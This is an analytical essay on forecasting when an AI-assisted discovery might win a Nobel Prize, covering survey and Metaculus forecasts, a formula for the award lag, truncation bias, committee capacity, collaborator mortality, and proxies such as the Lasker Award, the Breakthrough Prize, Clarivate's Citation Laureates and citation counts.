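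The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel, called LEAP, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered AI in science and medicine, and none of its five questions mentions the Nobel Prize. The closest is whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey.

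The median forecast of the 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the optimists cited a statement by the head of DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A more skeptical expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes about a year after the survey closed.

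Some respondents gave low numbers because they were forecasting the award of the prize, while others were forecasting the solution. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the prize, and the gap was more than seven years for the one problem already solved. Those forecasting the award concluded that AI was almost certain to miss the 2027 and 2030 dates, however good it became.

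An expert's Brier score can depend heavily on whether the solution or the award counts. If the solution counts, an expert who gave 10% for 2027 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is very bad. If only the award counts, it cannot come before September 2028, so the same expert scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The expert's understanding of AI is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from a two-year delay. The average wait for a science Nobel is about fourteen times as long.

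The respondents also interpreted "substantially assist" differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful acceleration of the work, while those with low forecasts tended to require more, and one of them pointed out that the criterion required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Responses to a question about drugs discovered by AI varied in the same way. People with high forecasts mostly took the term broadly, and some with low forecasts wondered whether fairly simple statistical methods counted. So two people can report very different probabilities while expecting much the same future. A question about an "AI-assisted prize" would cause the same confusion unless it defined assistance.

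The panel's later forecasts are only loosely comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers topics including AI's effect on society and the arrival of an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. The median expert expected AI to beat most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that it happens this century, and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates are about two decades after the one in Anthropic's survey, but the forecasts are compatible because an AI could make one great discovery in chemistry without outperforming most top lawyers.

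### How earlier questions about prizes ended

Forecasting websites, unlike surveys, record whether their members were right. Metaculus, one of the best known, combines its members' probabilities or dates into a community forecast. At least three of its finished questions depended on a prize.

During the pandemic, a member using the name "citizen" (2021) asked *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?* Thirty forecasters answered, with a median of 10 August 2027. Nobels are announced in October, so this median implied even odds of an award by October 2026. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won three years before that, on 2 October 2023.

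The question closed on 3 October 2021, so the forecasters could not update their forecasts as the vaccines succeeded. They may not have misjudged the committee's caution, because Karolinska Institutet honoured a discovery that was already 16 years old at the time of the forecasts. A forecaster who was thinking about new Covid-19 research might have been right about how long the committee will take to honour such research.

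Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*, which gave them until the end of 2029, resolved yes after Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won in 2024. It had 45 forecasters, and the final community forecast was 99%. That figure can reflect last-minute information, so it does not show that forecasters expected the prize years ahead. The community's baseline score was only 11.2, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect certainty scores 100. This suggests that the forecast was much lower for much of the time the question was open, although a question that resolves early can also produce a low score.

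The question was whether the creators would win, so nobody had to decide whether the AI or the people had made a discovery. The wording "any iteration" also meant that a prize for either AlphaFold2 or a later version would count.

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots that imitate people, based on Alan Turing's proposal that a machine which can pass for a human in conversation should count as intelligent. Five people answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which asked about a chatbot that passes Turing's test, and their median forecast was July 2031. Chatbots had become far better at conversation by March 2025, but Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous that month, probably because the contest had stopped running.

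Three cases are too few to show whether forecasters generally expect prizes later than they come. Even if a community's medians are calibrated, about half of all prizes will come before the median dates, so one early prize for Covid-19 is unsurprising.

The sample of resolved questions is also biased toward early prizes. A question about when a prize will come resolves early only if the prize comes early. If the answer is 2045, the question is still open today. Likewise, the AlphaFold question could resolve before 2030 only as a yes. Anyone who looks only at resolved questions will therefore think the committees award prizes faster than they do.

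The cases show how a question's wording affects its outcome. Metaculus could settle the Covid-19 and AlphaFold questions from the announcement because each question named a subject or a group of people that the awarding bodies could recognise under their normal rules. The Loebner question depended on an institution that did not last. The Nobel Prize is not at risk of ending, but the Academy could still do something a question's author had not foreseen, such as creating a separate prize for AI.

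### When an AI will win, according to Metaculus

The open question that comes closest to an AI Nobel is number 10411, Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022). Its forecast has moved several years since the early copies of the page:

| Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | April 2031 | December 2045 | January 2141 |
| 70 | June 2030 | December 2041 | 2088 |
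| 70 (June 2026) | 2029 | June 2039 | 2081 |

The lower quartile is the date by which the community gives a 25% chance that an AI will have won, and the upper quartile is the date for 75%. In the forecast with 67 people, these dates are 110 years apart. Quoting only the median, as in "forecasters expect an AI to win a Nobel in 2045", would leave out this uncertainty.

The median is late partly because the forecasters doubt that an AI will ever win. The same 67 forecasters put 18.7% on a date after 2199, which in practice includes "never". Assuming an AI wins by then, the median becomes the date by which their original forecast reaches about 40.7%, half of the remaining 81.3%. That date falls between the original lower quartile and median, at about 2040 if the probability is spread evenly between them. For someone who is confident that the rules will change one day, the forecast therefore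 implies a date about five years earlier than its median.

No published copy of the question appears to include its resolution criterion, and its title is ambiguous. Taken literally, "an AI" must itself be the laureate. The question was still open in June 2026, which supports this reading, because Metaculus evidently did not think AlphaFold's prize had settled it. But people often forecast from a title, and some of the 70 forecasters may have had a prize for AI-assisted work in mind.

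On the literal reading, the lower quartile, a 25% chance by April 2031, looks too early. That date leaves only the four prize rounds from 2027 to 2030 for an awarding body to make AI systems eligible and then choose one over its human creators. An AI-assisted prize by then is much more plausible, since it needs only an award as quick as the one for AlphaFold.

Forecasters also have little reason to be careful with this question. It closes in 2100, and Metaculus has scheduled its resolution for 2200. If no AI wins in the next few decades, most of the people who answered will never receive a score. The number of forecasters rose only from 67 to 70, and with so few people, changes in the forecast may reflect who last updated more than any news about AI or the Nobel Prizes.

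The play-money market *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030* would be settled by a discovery rather than a prize. Its description requires work worthy of a Nobel Prize in "a legitimate field" and excludes "some obscure theorem" and technical tasks such as managing a fusion reactor. Traders gave this a probability of 86%.

Traders disagreed about whether the discovery had already happened. One argued that AlphaFold should count because it had won a Breakthrough Prize, and another thought the market should perhaps have resolved yes already. A third proposed that it resolve yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel, which it has since done. Another asked the market's creator why AlphaFold did not count. Without an answer, traders who thought the discovery had already been made were buying the same shares as traders who expected a new one by 2030, so the price of 86% combines the two beliefs in unknown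 proportions.

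## Combining a discovery date with the award lag

Because of the award lag, someone who is sure that AI will make a Nobel-winning discovery next year should still give that discovery only about a one-in-seven chance of having won the prize ten years later. A short calculation shows how the lag affects any dated forecast.

### The formula

To find the chance that a discovery will have won a prize by a certain year, a forecaster takes each earlier year in turn and multiplies three numbers. They are the chance that the discovery happens in that year, the chance that such a discovery ever wins, and the chance that the wait is short enough if it does win. The sum over all the years is the answer:

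P(*T*) = Σ *p*(*d*) · *w* · *F*(*T* − *d*)

Here *T* is the deadline, *p*(*d*) is the chance of the discovery in year *d*, *w* is the chance that it ever wins, and *F*(*k*) is the chance that a winning discovery gets the prize within *k* years.

Suppose that a physics discovery has a 20% chance of happening in 2028 and a 30% chance of happening in 2030, that *w* is 75%, and that the deadline is 2038. If *F* is 15% for ten years and 12% for eight, the chance of a prize by the deadline is

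0.2 × 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.12 ≈ 5%

although the discovery itself is as likely as not.

The value of *w* depends on the wording of the forecast. Jack Clark predicted a discovery that "will subsequently get" a prize, so a probability for that claim already includes winning the prize, and *w* is 1. A forecast of a Nobel-level discovery needs a separate *w*. Nobody has measured it, but physicists seem to make about four worthy discoveries for every three that the committee honours, which suggests 75%. This estimate is rough, so results that depend on it are only illustrative.

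### A discovery in April 2027

A discovery made in April 2027 would normally have its first chance of a prize in October 2028, so it would have nine chances, from 2028 to 2036, in the ten years after it was made.

The shares that Becattini and colleagues found for prizes since 1985 give values for *F*. If the discovery is certain to win eventually, its chance of winning within ten years is about 15% in physics, 18% in chemistry and 9% in medicine. Within twenty years, the chances are about 40%, 48% and 51%.

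None of the six science prizes awarded since AlphaFold's came within ten years of the work it recognized. If these shares still hold, the chance of that result is (0.85 × 0.82 × 0.91)², or about 40%, so this small sample is no reason to abandon the shares.

A smooth curve is useful for the years in between and beyond. One that fits the physics shares well is

*F*(*k*) = 1 − (1 + *k*/15) · e^(−*k*/15)

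which gives 14% for ten years, 38% for twenty and an average wait of 30 years. On this curve, a winning discovery from 2027 has an even chance of having its prize by about 2052, and a 90% chance only by about 2085. An organiser who was willing to mark one correct forecast in ten as wrong would therefore have to keep the question open for 58 years.

### A discovery at an unknown time

Most forecasters give a period rather than a month. Suppose a discovery is certain to happen at a random time in the next ten years, and certain to win a Nobel Prize eventually. The committee would have about nine years to honour it before the period ends if it happens in the first year, almost none if it happens in the last, and five on average.

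If the chance of a physics prize grows evenly to 15% over ten years, the chance of a prize inside the period is therefore half that, 7.5%. It is 9% in chemistry and 4.5% in medicine. These figures are a little too high, since very few prizes come in the first two or three years. The smooth curve accounts for this and gives about 5% in physics.

Doubling the period to twenty years triples the chance on the curve to 16%, because a typical discovery then has ten years to win instead of five. That is still low, given that the discovery was certain to happen. A forecaster who says "AI will win a Nobel within ten years" but means that AI will make the discovery in that time has overstated the chance of the prize by a factor of more than ten.

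### Ten years without a prize

If 200 forecasts of Nobel-winning physics discoveries each have an even chance of being right, about 100 of the discoveries have happened. After ten years, about 15 of those have won the prize. Of the 185 forecasts without a prize, 85 are still correct, so any one of the 185 has a 46% chance of being correct (85/185).

So ten years without a prize should lower a forecaster's belief only from 50% to 46%. The effect is similar in the other two fields, and even twenty years leave a good deal of room for belief:

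| Field | Belief at the start | After 10 years without a prize | After 20 years without a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 45% | 34% |
| Medicine | 50% | 48% | 33% |

In physics, a belief that starts at 90% would still be at 88% after ten years. On the smooth curve, a belief that starts at 50% takes about 56 years to fall to 10%.

A prize would immediately settle that the discovery deserved one. But if the discovery doesn't win in the first ten years after it is made, supporters and critics will learn almost nothing from the Nobel announcements in that period.

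The lack of a prize would be stronger evidence if the discovery were of a kind that committees honour quickly. Before 1940, 61% of physics prizes came within ten years of the discovery. If the same share applied to, say, software that other scientists can test immediately, ten years without a prize would lower a 50% belief to 28%.

### Lags counted back and lags counted forward

All these results use the lag counted back from the award, because that is what researchers have published. Becattini and colleagues point out that they arranged their data by award year, so future prizes for work already published cannot change the points on their graphs. But a forecaster needs the lag counted forward from the discovery, which can be very different.

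Epidemiologists have the same problem with the delay between infection and symptoms. Park, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, connect the two ways of counting with an equation that also works for prizes:

*W*(*p*) · *P*(*p*) · *f*(*τ*) = *S*(*s*) · *b*(*τ*)

*P*(*p*) is the number of Nobel-level discoveries made in year *p*, *W*(*p*) is the share of them that ever win, and *f*(*τ*) is the share of those winners that wait exactly *τ* years for the prize. *S*(*s*) is the number of works that the committees honour in year *s*, and *b*(*τ*) is the share of those works that are *τ* years old. When *τ* = *s* − *p*, the products *P*(*p*)*W*(*p*)*f*(*τ*) and *S*(*s*)*b*(*τ*) are equal, because both count the works discovered in year *p* and honoured in year *s*.

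If the number of eventual winners is the same every year and the wait is stable, *f* and *b* are identical. If the number of eventual winners grows at a constant rate *r*, *b* is proportional to e^(−*rτ*) · *f*. This gives long waits less weight, so the average lag counted back is always shorter than the true average wait.

The effect can be large. Suppose AI-assisted discoveries follow the smooth curve, with an average wait of 30 years, and the number that eventually win grows by about 10% a year. After several decades of this growth, the average lag for a year's AI-assisted prizes would be 12 years.

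The first prizes after a sudden burst of discoveries would mislead people even more. If the burst began in 2027 and continued at a steady rate, no discovery from it could have waited more than ten years by 2037. Those that had won by then would have waited less than five years on average, although the true average was 30. Commentators would probably conclude, wrongly, that the committees had started to recognize AI discoveries faster.

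Epidemiologists call this right truncation, which means the data contain only cases whose outcome has already happened. Hospital planners who count only discharged patients see too many short stays, according to *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, because recent arrivals are in the data only if they left quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020 in which the estimated average time from Covid-19 infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days afterwards. Without the correction, a 10-day quarantine seemed long enough to catch 99% of cases, but 14 days were needed.

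Charniga and colleagues recommend following cases forward from the first event and correcting for those still in progress. If someone listed the Nobel-level discoveries made in, say, 1990, including those that have not won, a statistician could treat each discovery without a prize as a wait of at least 36 years and use standard survival analysis.

Because the lag is growing, the published averages are also too short for new discoveries. In physics, the average lag counted back from the award year has grown by about 0.27 years per year since the 1950s. If that continued, a discovery from 2027 would be 28 years old in 2055, but the average laureate that year would have waited about 39 years. The discovery would not reach the average age until around 2070, when it was about 43 years old.

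That is an extreme case, since the growth must stop eventually. If the average wait reached 43 years and the curve kept its shape, the chance of a prize within ten years would fall from 14% to 8%. Growth in the lag therefore means that the published shares overstate the chance of a single discovery winning a prize within a given time, although the first AI-assisted prizes will make those shares look too low.

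### Six works a year

The committees can honour at most two works per prize, or six a year across physics, chemistry and medicine. Under §5 of the Nobel Foundation's statutes, an awarding body that finds no work good enough can reserve the prize money for the following year. A single year's total could therefore exceed six, but the long-run average cannot.

The usual number is smaller. The physics prize has honored an average of 1.34 works a year since 1972, and if chemistry and medicine are similar, the total for all three is about four a year. In 2026 each science prize had a single citation.

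If all three fields produce worthy discoveries at the rate estimated for physics, there are now about 5.4 a year, and roughly three in four of them win. If AI raised the number tenfold, to 54, then *w*, the share that ever win, would fall from about 75% to 11%, even if the committees filled all six places every year. The chance that any particular discovery wins by a given date would fall in proportion.

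Who waited would depend on the order in which the committees chose discoveries. If they chose them in the order they were made, the queue would grow by 48 a year and reach 480 after ten years, enough for 80 years of prizes. Most of the discoverers near the end would die before their turn came. If the committees chose the best new work instead, a few discoveries would win quickly and the rest would never win. Committees would probably do something in between, but most discoveries would go unrewarded whatever the order.

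The meaning of "Nobel-level" would change too. If it means "as important as the discoveries that win", and only the best six of 54 win, many discoveries that would have won in 2020 would no longer qualify. A forecaster can avoid this by tying the standard to prizes from a fixed period, such as 2000 to 2020.

The limit also puts a ceiling on Clark's forecast if "in April 2027" means that month alone. When the committees honour about four works a year, a typical month produces a third of an eventual winner. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance of at least one in a given month is

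1 − e^(−1/3) ≈ 28%

and with six works a year it is 39%. So even if AI took part in every important discovery in the world, the literal forecast would probably have a less than even chance of coming true. Future committees could raise it only by choosing unusually many discoveries from around 2027. Over the eleven months from the lecture to the end of April, four works a year would make at least one eventual winner almost certain, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on AI's share of the work.

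### Whether the collaborators live long enough

A prize also needs a human collaborator who is still alive when the committee is ready. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the number of Americans who would reach each age at the death rates of 2023. For men, it implies these chances of surviving the wait:

| Age at discovery | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
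|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 94% | 87% | 74% |
| 40 | 96% | 89% | 76% | 54% |
| 50 | 93% | 79% | 56% | 21% |
| 60 | 85% | 60% | 23% | 1% |

Women do better. A woman of 50 has a 68% chance of living another 30 years.

Multiplying the 15% for a physics prize within ten years by one of these figures would count deaths twice, because Becattini and colleagues counted only winners, who had all survived to receive the prize. Mortality belongs in *w*, the chance that the discovery ever wins.

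If the committee takes 30 years to recognize a discovery and the only person with a claim is a 50-year-old man, there is a 44% chance that he dies before the prize can be awarded. With three such men, the chance that all of them die first is only 9%, assuming their deaths are independent. If the wait is 43 years, as the trend in physics would imply, that chance rises to 69%. Death is therefore a minor obstacle for a team at today's lags, but it would become a serious one if the lags kept growing.

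The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured Henri Kagan this year for a discovery he made 40 years ago. He was lucky to live long enough, since only about 7% of men aged 55 would live another 40 years at the American death rates of 2023. If Kagan had died before this year, Kenso Soai could still have won for his later work on the same puzzle.

However, eminent scientists live longer than the table implies. *The Low Mortality of a Learned Society* compared members of the Austrian Academy of Sciences between 1847 and 2005 with the Austrian population and found much lower mortality among the members. If the collaborators' death rates were half those in the table, the chance of all three 50-year-old men dying within 30 years would fall from 9% to 2%, and the chance within 43 years would fall from 69% to 29%. The table also assumes that medicine stops improving, which seems unlikely in a world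 with many AI-assisted discoveries.

At the table's death rates, three male collaborators aged 50 in 2027 have an even chance of all being dead by about 2067, when someone could first prove a forecast like Clark's wrong. For three men aged 30, that date is about 2087. Anyone else with a good claim to the prize, such as the scientist who confirmed the result, would make the date later.

### The inputs that matter most

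Consider a forecaster who gives a 50% chance to a Nobel-level physics discovery in April 2027, takes *w* as 75%, and asks about a prize within ten years. The answer is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.15, or 5.6%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input | Low value | Chance of a prize | High value | Chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the discovery | 10% | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that it ever wins | 11%, after a tenfold rise in discoveries | 0.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
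| Share of winners honoured within ten years | 8%, if the lag keeps growing | 3% | 61%, as before 1940 | 23% |
| Deadline | 5 years | 2% | 20 years | 15% |

The three probabilities are multiplied, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. A quick award is the only single change that makes a prize within ten years reasonably likely, and many competing discoveries would reduce the chance the most. Being certain of the discovery raises the chance only a little. A forecaster could improve an estimate of what AI will do in 2027 and still be wrong about the prize because of what the committee does afterwards.

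The answer is very different if any AI-assisted prize counts. The lag should then be counted back from the prize to the discovery, because the question starts from the prizes. For example, if the committees behave as they have since 1985, about 14% of science prizes in 2037 should go to work less than ten years old. If AI assisted in half of the discoveries made since the start of 2027, about 7% of the 2037 prizes should go to AI-assisted work.

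Combining the years from 2028 to 2037, with the smooth curve for all three fields and one work per prize, gives the chance of at least one more AI-assisted science prize after AlphaFold's:

| Share of Nobel-level discoveries from 2027 that are AI-assisted | Chance of at least one prize for them by 2037 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 85% |

These chances leave out AI-assisted discoveries from before 2027, which could also win. The limit of six works doesn't lower the chances, because only one winning work needs to be AI-assisted.

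The share in the first column depends as much on the definition of "AI-assisted" as on the technology. It may already be close to 100% if using an AI to write code or search the literature counts, but it could be 10% or less if the AI has to take the decisive step.

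## Other prizes and citation counts as substitutes

A Nobel Prize will rarely settle a forecast within ten years, so forecasters might do better with a proxy they can measure sooner. They could use other science awards or count how often later papers cite a discovery.

### The Lasker Award

The Lasker Awards for medical research began in 1945 and are nicknamed "America's Nobels". The jury gives a basic award for a discovery that opens a new area of biomedical science, and a clinical award for an advance that improves the lives of many thousands of people. The jury's chair, Joseph Goldstein, has won both a Lasker and a Nobel, according to the Lasker Foundation's *The Lasker Awards*.

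According to the Lasker Foundation's *award nominations*, the research awards go to individuals, and organisations can win only the award for public service. *Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) notes that winners must be alive at the announcement. The criteria don't mention AI. Nominators must address whether other people contributed to the discovery, or the foundation returns the nomination. This would be a natural place to describe an AI's part, but the foundation keeps nominations confidential for 50 years.

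According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, more than half of the winners of the Lasker basic research award go on to win a Nobel. *'America's Nobel' prizes go to sleep and hemophilia researchers* (Live Science, 2026) reports that sleep researchers won the award in 2026. If that rate holds, they have a better than even chance of winning a Nobel.

The Lasker jury also misses many future laureates. *Bibliometric analysis of Nobelists' awards and landmark papers in physiology or medicine* (Ye, Xing and colleagues, 2013) covers 66 people who won the medicine prize between 1983 and 2012. According to a summary of the study in *Who is who in cardiovascular research?*, almost 60% of them already had a Lasker, so the jury had missed about 27.

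The Lasker can also come long after a discovery. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won one in 2021, 16 years after their paper on messenger RNA and only two years before their Nobel. Karl Deisseroth and Peter Hegemann also won in 2021, five years before their Nobel for optogenetics. Dieter Oesterhelt, who shared that Lasker, died in 2022. Among recent laureates, Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun probably had the longest gap between the two prizes. They won a Lasker in 2008 and a Nobel in 2024 for discovering microRNA, a class of tiny molecules that regulate genes, but even their Lasker came 15 years after the discovery.

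### Clarivate's Citation Laureates

Each September since 2002, the analytics company Clarivate has named researchers whose work it considers "of Nobel class". Its analysts start with roughly the most-cited 0.02% of papers. Clarivate says they then consider the work's novelty, its effect on society and related fields, the other awards it has won, and how well it fits the history of the Nobel Prize. AI is not mentioned in these criteria either.

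Clarivate (2025) reports that 89 of the 465 people it had named by the end of 2025, or 19%, have won a Nobel so far. Over the same years, the committees gave prizes to 234 people in the four fields that Clarivate covers, which include economics. Clarivate's list included 38% of these laureates and missed the other 145.

Both percentages count the same 89 people, but one divides them by everyone Clarivate named and the other by everyone who won. A longer list can improve one figure while making the other worse. If Clarivate had named another 1,000 researchers and 50 of them had won, its list would have included 59% of the laureates, but only 9% of the people on it would have won.

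For an AI-assisted discovery on the list, a forecaster can use the share of listed people who have won so far, which is 19% and will rise as more of them win. The list has included just 38% of laureates, so a discovery's absence from it is only weak evidence that the discovery will never win.

Almost 70% of the medicine laureates whom Ye and colleagues studied had already won a Gairdner Award, a Canadian prize for medical research. But of the 349 Gairdners awarded from 1959 to 2018, only 86, or 25%, went to people who then won a Nobel by 2018. The share was 38% for awards from the 1980s and 11% for those since 2010, largely because the recent winners had had less time to win a Nobel.

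Clarivate has listed a larger share of Nobel laureates in advance in recent years. In September 2021, Clarivate (2021) counted 59 laureates it had listed before they won, or 32% of the laureates since 2002. Over the next five prize rounds, it had listed 30 of 51, or 59%. Its analysts may have become better at choosing, but the list had also become much longer.

Those 30 people waited a median of eight years between appearing on the list and winning the prize, with a range from 0 to 16, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pronostics Nobel* (2026). The median covers only winners, so it leaves out everyone still waiting. Before the 2025 prizes, 382 people on the list had not won, and six of them then did, so someone on the list has less than a 2% chance of winning in a single year. Clarivate added 22 more names in September 2026, according to Research Information's *Clarivate names 22 Citation Laureates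 for 2026* (2026).

### The Breakthrough Prize

The Breakthrough Prize, worth $3 million, can come much sooner than a Nobel. Its *Rules* for life sciences favour recent developments, and nominators may not cite papers more than 15 years old. A paper from April 2027 could support a nomination until 2042. That doesn't guarantee a quick award, because a nominator can cite later papers on the same work. Ambros and Ruvkun received the prize about two decades after discovering microRNA.

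The selection committee for the Breakthrough Prize in physics can award a special prize at any time, without nominations. It awarded one for the detection of gravitational waves in May 2016, less than three months after the announcement and 17 months before the Nobel. AlphaFold's leaders won a Breakthrough Prize in 2022 and a Lasker in 2023, and Clarivate named them Citation Laureates in 2024, weeks before their Nobel.

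Any number of people can share the Breakthrough Prize in physics, and collaborations can share the one in life sciences, so the committee would not have to pick three names from a large team. The rules don't mention AI, but the call for the 2027 prizes says that anyone may nominate "another person" and that the physics prize is for an "individual or individuals" (Breakthrough Prize, 2026). That wording suggests that the organisers had humans in mind.

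Twenty-eight people won the Breakthrough Prize in Life Sciences in its first four rounds, from 2013 to 2016. Seven of them have since won a Nobel, and one already had. Of the 13 people who won the Nobel for medicine between 2021 and 2026, at least seven had already won a Breakthrough Prize.

The record in physics is worse. None of the nine theorists who received the first Breakthrough physics prizes in 2012 has won a Nobel. Several of them work on ideas such as string theory, which no experiment has confirmed, and the Nobel committee almost always waits for confirmation. The Breakthrough committee can be quicker partly because it doesn't require confirmation. Its physics prize is therefore a poor predictor of Nobels for theories, but a better one for observations such as gravitational waves.

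### Why citations stopped picking out winners

Eugene Garfield, who founded the institute that now compiles Clarivate's list, began comparing citation counts with Nobel Prizes in the 1960s. He found that many of the most-cited scientists had won or went on to win, and that laureates were cited markedly more than other scientists. He hoped the counts could identify a group of likely winners, but admitted that the committees' choices were too subjective to forecast systematically.

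Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, tested the idea on 330 physics and chemistry laureates from 1901 to 2007 and on 1,595 nominees from 1901 to 1945, with each nominee counted once per nomination.

For every year, the researchers listed the 500 physicists and the 500 chemists with the most citations in their field's journals. They also ranked scientists by centrality, which measures how many other authors are cited alongside a scientist in later papers. They then lined up all the laureates by the year of their prize and averaged their ranks in the years before and after it. The two rankings gave nearly identical results.

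Up to 1945, a typical winner rose through the citation rankings faster than the nominees did and peaked around the year of the prize. An observer could have used a rapid rise as a sign of a coming prize. A fairly large share of the winners were also among the 20 or 50 most-cited scientists in their field.

After 1970 the rise almost disappeared. Laureates ranked outside the top 500 became the dominant group, which Gingras and Wallace thought made prediction "almost futile". They blamed the growth of science, which has split physics and chemistry into many specialties, so that a scientist can lead one without standing out in the field as a whole. The 2001 physics prize, for example, honoured experiments done only six years earlier on a new state of matter, the Bose–Einstein condensate. The laureates were famous among the physicists trying to make such condensates but ranked very low in physics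 overall.

The committee's shift from mostly theorists to mostly experimenters may explain part of the decline in physics winners' average citation rank. On a scale up to 500, where a higher score means more citations, theorists who won between 1941 and 2000 averaged 234 and experimenters 61. The committee honoured 32 theorists and 11 experimenters from 1961 to 1980, and 7 theorists and 38 experimenters from 1981 to 2000. This shift would have lowered the winners' average rank even if citations had remained just as useful for comparing experimenters.

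Ranking scientists within their own specialties might restore some of the signal. Gingras and Wallace doubt that it would help much, because there are so many specialties and at most three people can share each prize.

Forecasts about AI concern discoveries, so citations of a single paper may be more relevant than a scientist's rank. Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity*, compared 108 prizewinning papers with the 10,000 papers with the most citations ten years after publication. Most of the 108 were among them. Even if all of them had been, they would have made up only about 1% of the 10,000, although other years' prizes would add some. The researchers excluded 17 other prizewinning papers because they had too few citations after ten years to analyse.

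Ye and colleagues found similar exceptions in medicine, where 23% of the laureates' landmark papers had fewer than 400 citations. Five laureates whose landmark papers each had more than 6,000 citations won within ten years. Among laureates since 1945, those with twice as many citations waited about 10% less time in physics and 6% less in chemistry. Very high counts are therefore some evidence that a prize will come early, but only for work that eventually wins one.

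Many scientists with records as good as those of Nobel laureates never win the prize. *Do Nobel Laureates Create Prize-Winning Networks?* paired 68 medicine laureates with 68 other scientists who worked in the same broad field and had started publishing at about the same time. Both groups had an average h-index of 72, meaning a typical member had written 72 papers with at least 72 citations each.

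### Displacement measures and machine learning

Some newer measures look at how far a paper displaces earlier work rather than how often scientists cite it. A common one, the disruption index, is

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the discovery but none of the work it built on, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the older work. If *a* is 60 and *b* and *c* are 20 each, *D* is 0.4. A score near 1 means scientists have stopped citing the older work, and a negative score means they usually cite the two together.

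The index should pick out discoveries that begin a new field, but it is likely to miss confirmations. The 2012 observation of the Higgs boson led to a Nobel the following year, but its score is lowered because physicists who cite it will often cite the 1964 theories too. The index also takes years to settle because later papers have to accumulate. Researchers can test such measures with *SciSciNet*, a public database that includes 87,316 publications by science laureates from 1900 to 2016.

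A machine-learning model could combine all these signals, but laureates are so rare that even an accurate model would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 100,000 scientists will win. A model that flags 90% of them and only 1% of the others would flag 45 future laureates and about 1,000 people who will never win, so only about 4% of its picks would be right.

The model would also have few examples to learn from. *All Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine* lists 232 laureates from 1901 to 2025. The early ones would be poor examples, because the rapid rise that distinguished winners before 1945 has almost disappeared. AlphaFold's would be its only example of an AI-assisted prize.

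### Citations in AI-written papers

AI can now write scientific papers cheaply, and each new paper adds citations to older ones. If the number of papers tripled and each still cited 30 others, total citations would triple. A fixed threshold such as 2,000 citations would then be much easier to reach.

A percentage threshold solves only part of this problem. If the number of papers grew from one million to three million a year, the top 0.02% would grow from 200 papers to 600, but the number of Nobel Prizes would stay the same. Counting a fixed number of papers, such as the top 200 each year, would correct for growth that affects every subject equally.

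No citation ranking corrects for deliberate inflation. A company could have its AI agents write 500 papers that build on one of its own discoveries, giving it more citations than nearly a quarter of the landmark papers in medicine that Ye and colleagues studied. The papers might even be honest and correct. A judge could count only independent groups' experiments that rely on the discovery, but those take longer to appear, so the proxy would be slower.

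Prize juries are harder to manipulate than citation counts because jurors can judge whether the citations reflect the work's merit. But juries have other weaknesses. Past winners of the Breakthrough Prize help choose new ones, and its founders include Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies would benefit if an AI discovery won.

| Proxy | Speed | Accuracy | Openness to AI-made work | Resistance to manipulation |
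|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasker Award | often 15 years or more after the work | best record, but only in medicine | research awards for individuals only | high |
| Breakthrough Prize | sometimes within months | fair in life sciences, poor for physics theories | no limit on the size of a human team | fairly high |
| Citation Laureates | a median of 8 years before the Nobel, for those who win | 19% of names right so far | names researchers only | fairly high, since analysts check the counts |
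| Citation counts | a few years | many false alarms | papers count whoever made the discovery | low |

Of these proxies, citation counts are the most able to include work done by an AI alone, but they are also the easiest to inflate. For an AI-assisted discovery in medicine, the Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award would be the strongest single sign that a Nobel is likely.

### The committees' preferences

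Checking a proxy against past Nobel Prizes tests whether it predicts the committees' choices, which is not quite the same as measuring importance. Clarivate's analysts deliberately consider Nobel precedent, and a model trained on laureates would reflect it, so such proxies will be biased toward the fields the committees prefer.

Those preferences are strong. Szell and colleagues found that 60 of their 108 prizewinning papers attracted very little interest outside the award's field. No prize went to work with a large influence on both physics and the life sciences, or on physics, the life sciences and chemistry together. Yet 220 of the 10,000 most-cited papers had this kind of influence, and AI was one of the two most common subjects among them.

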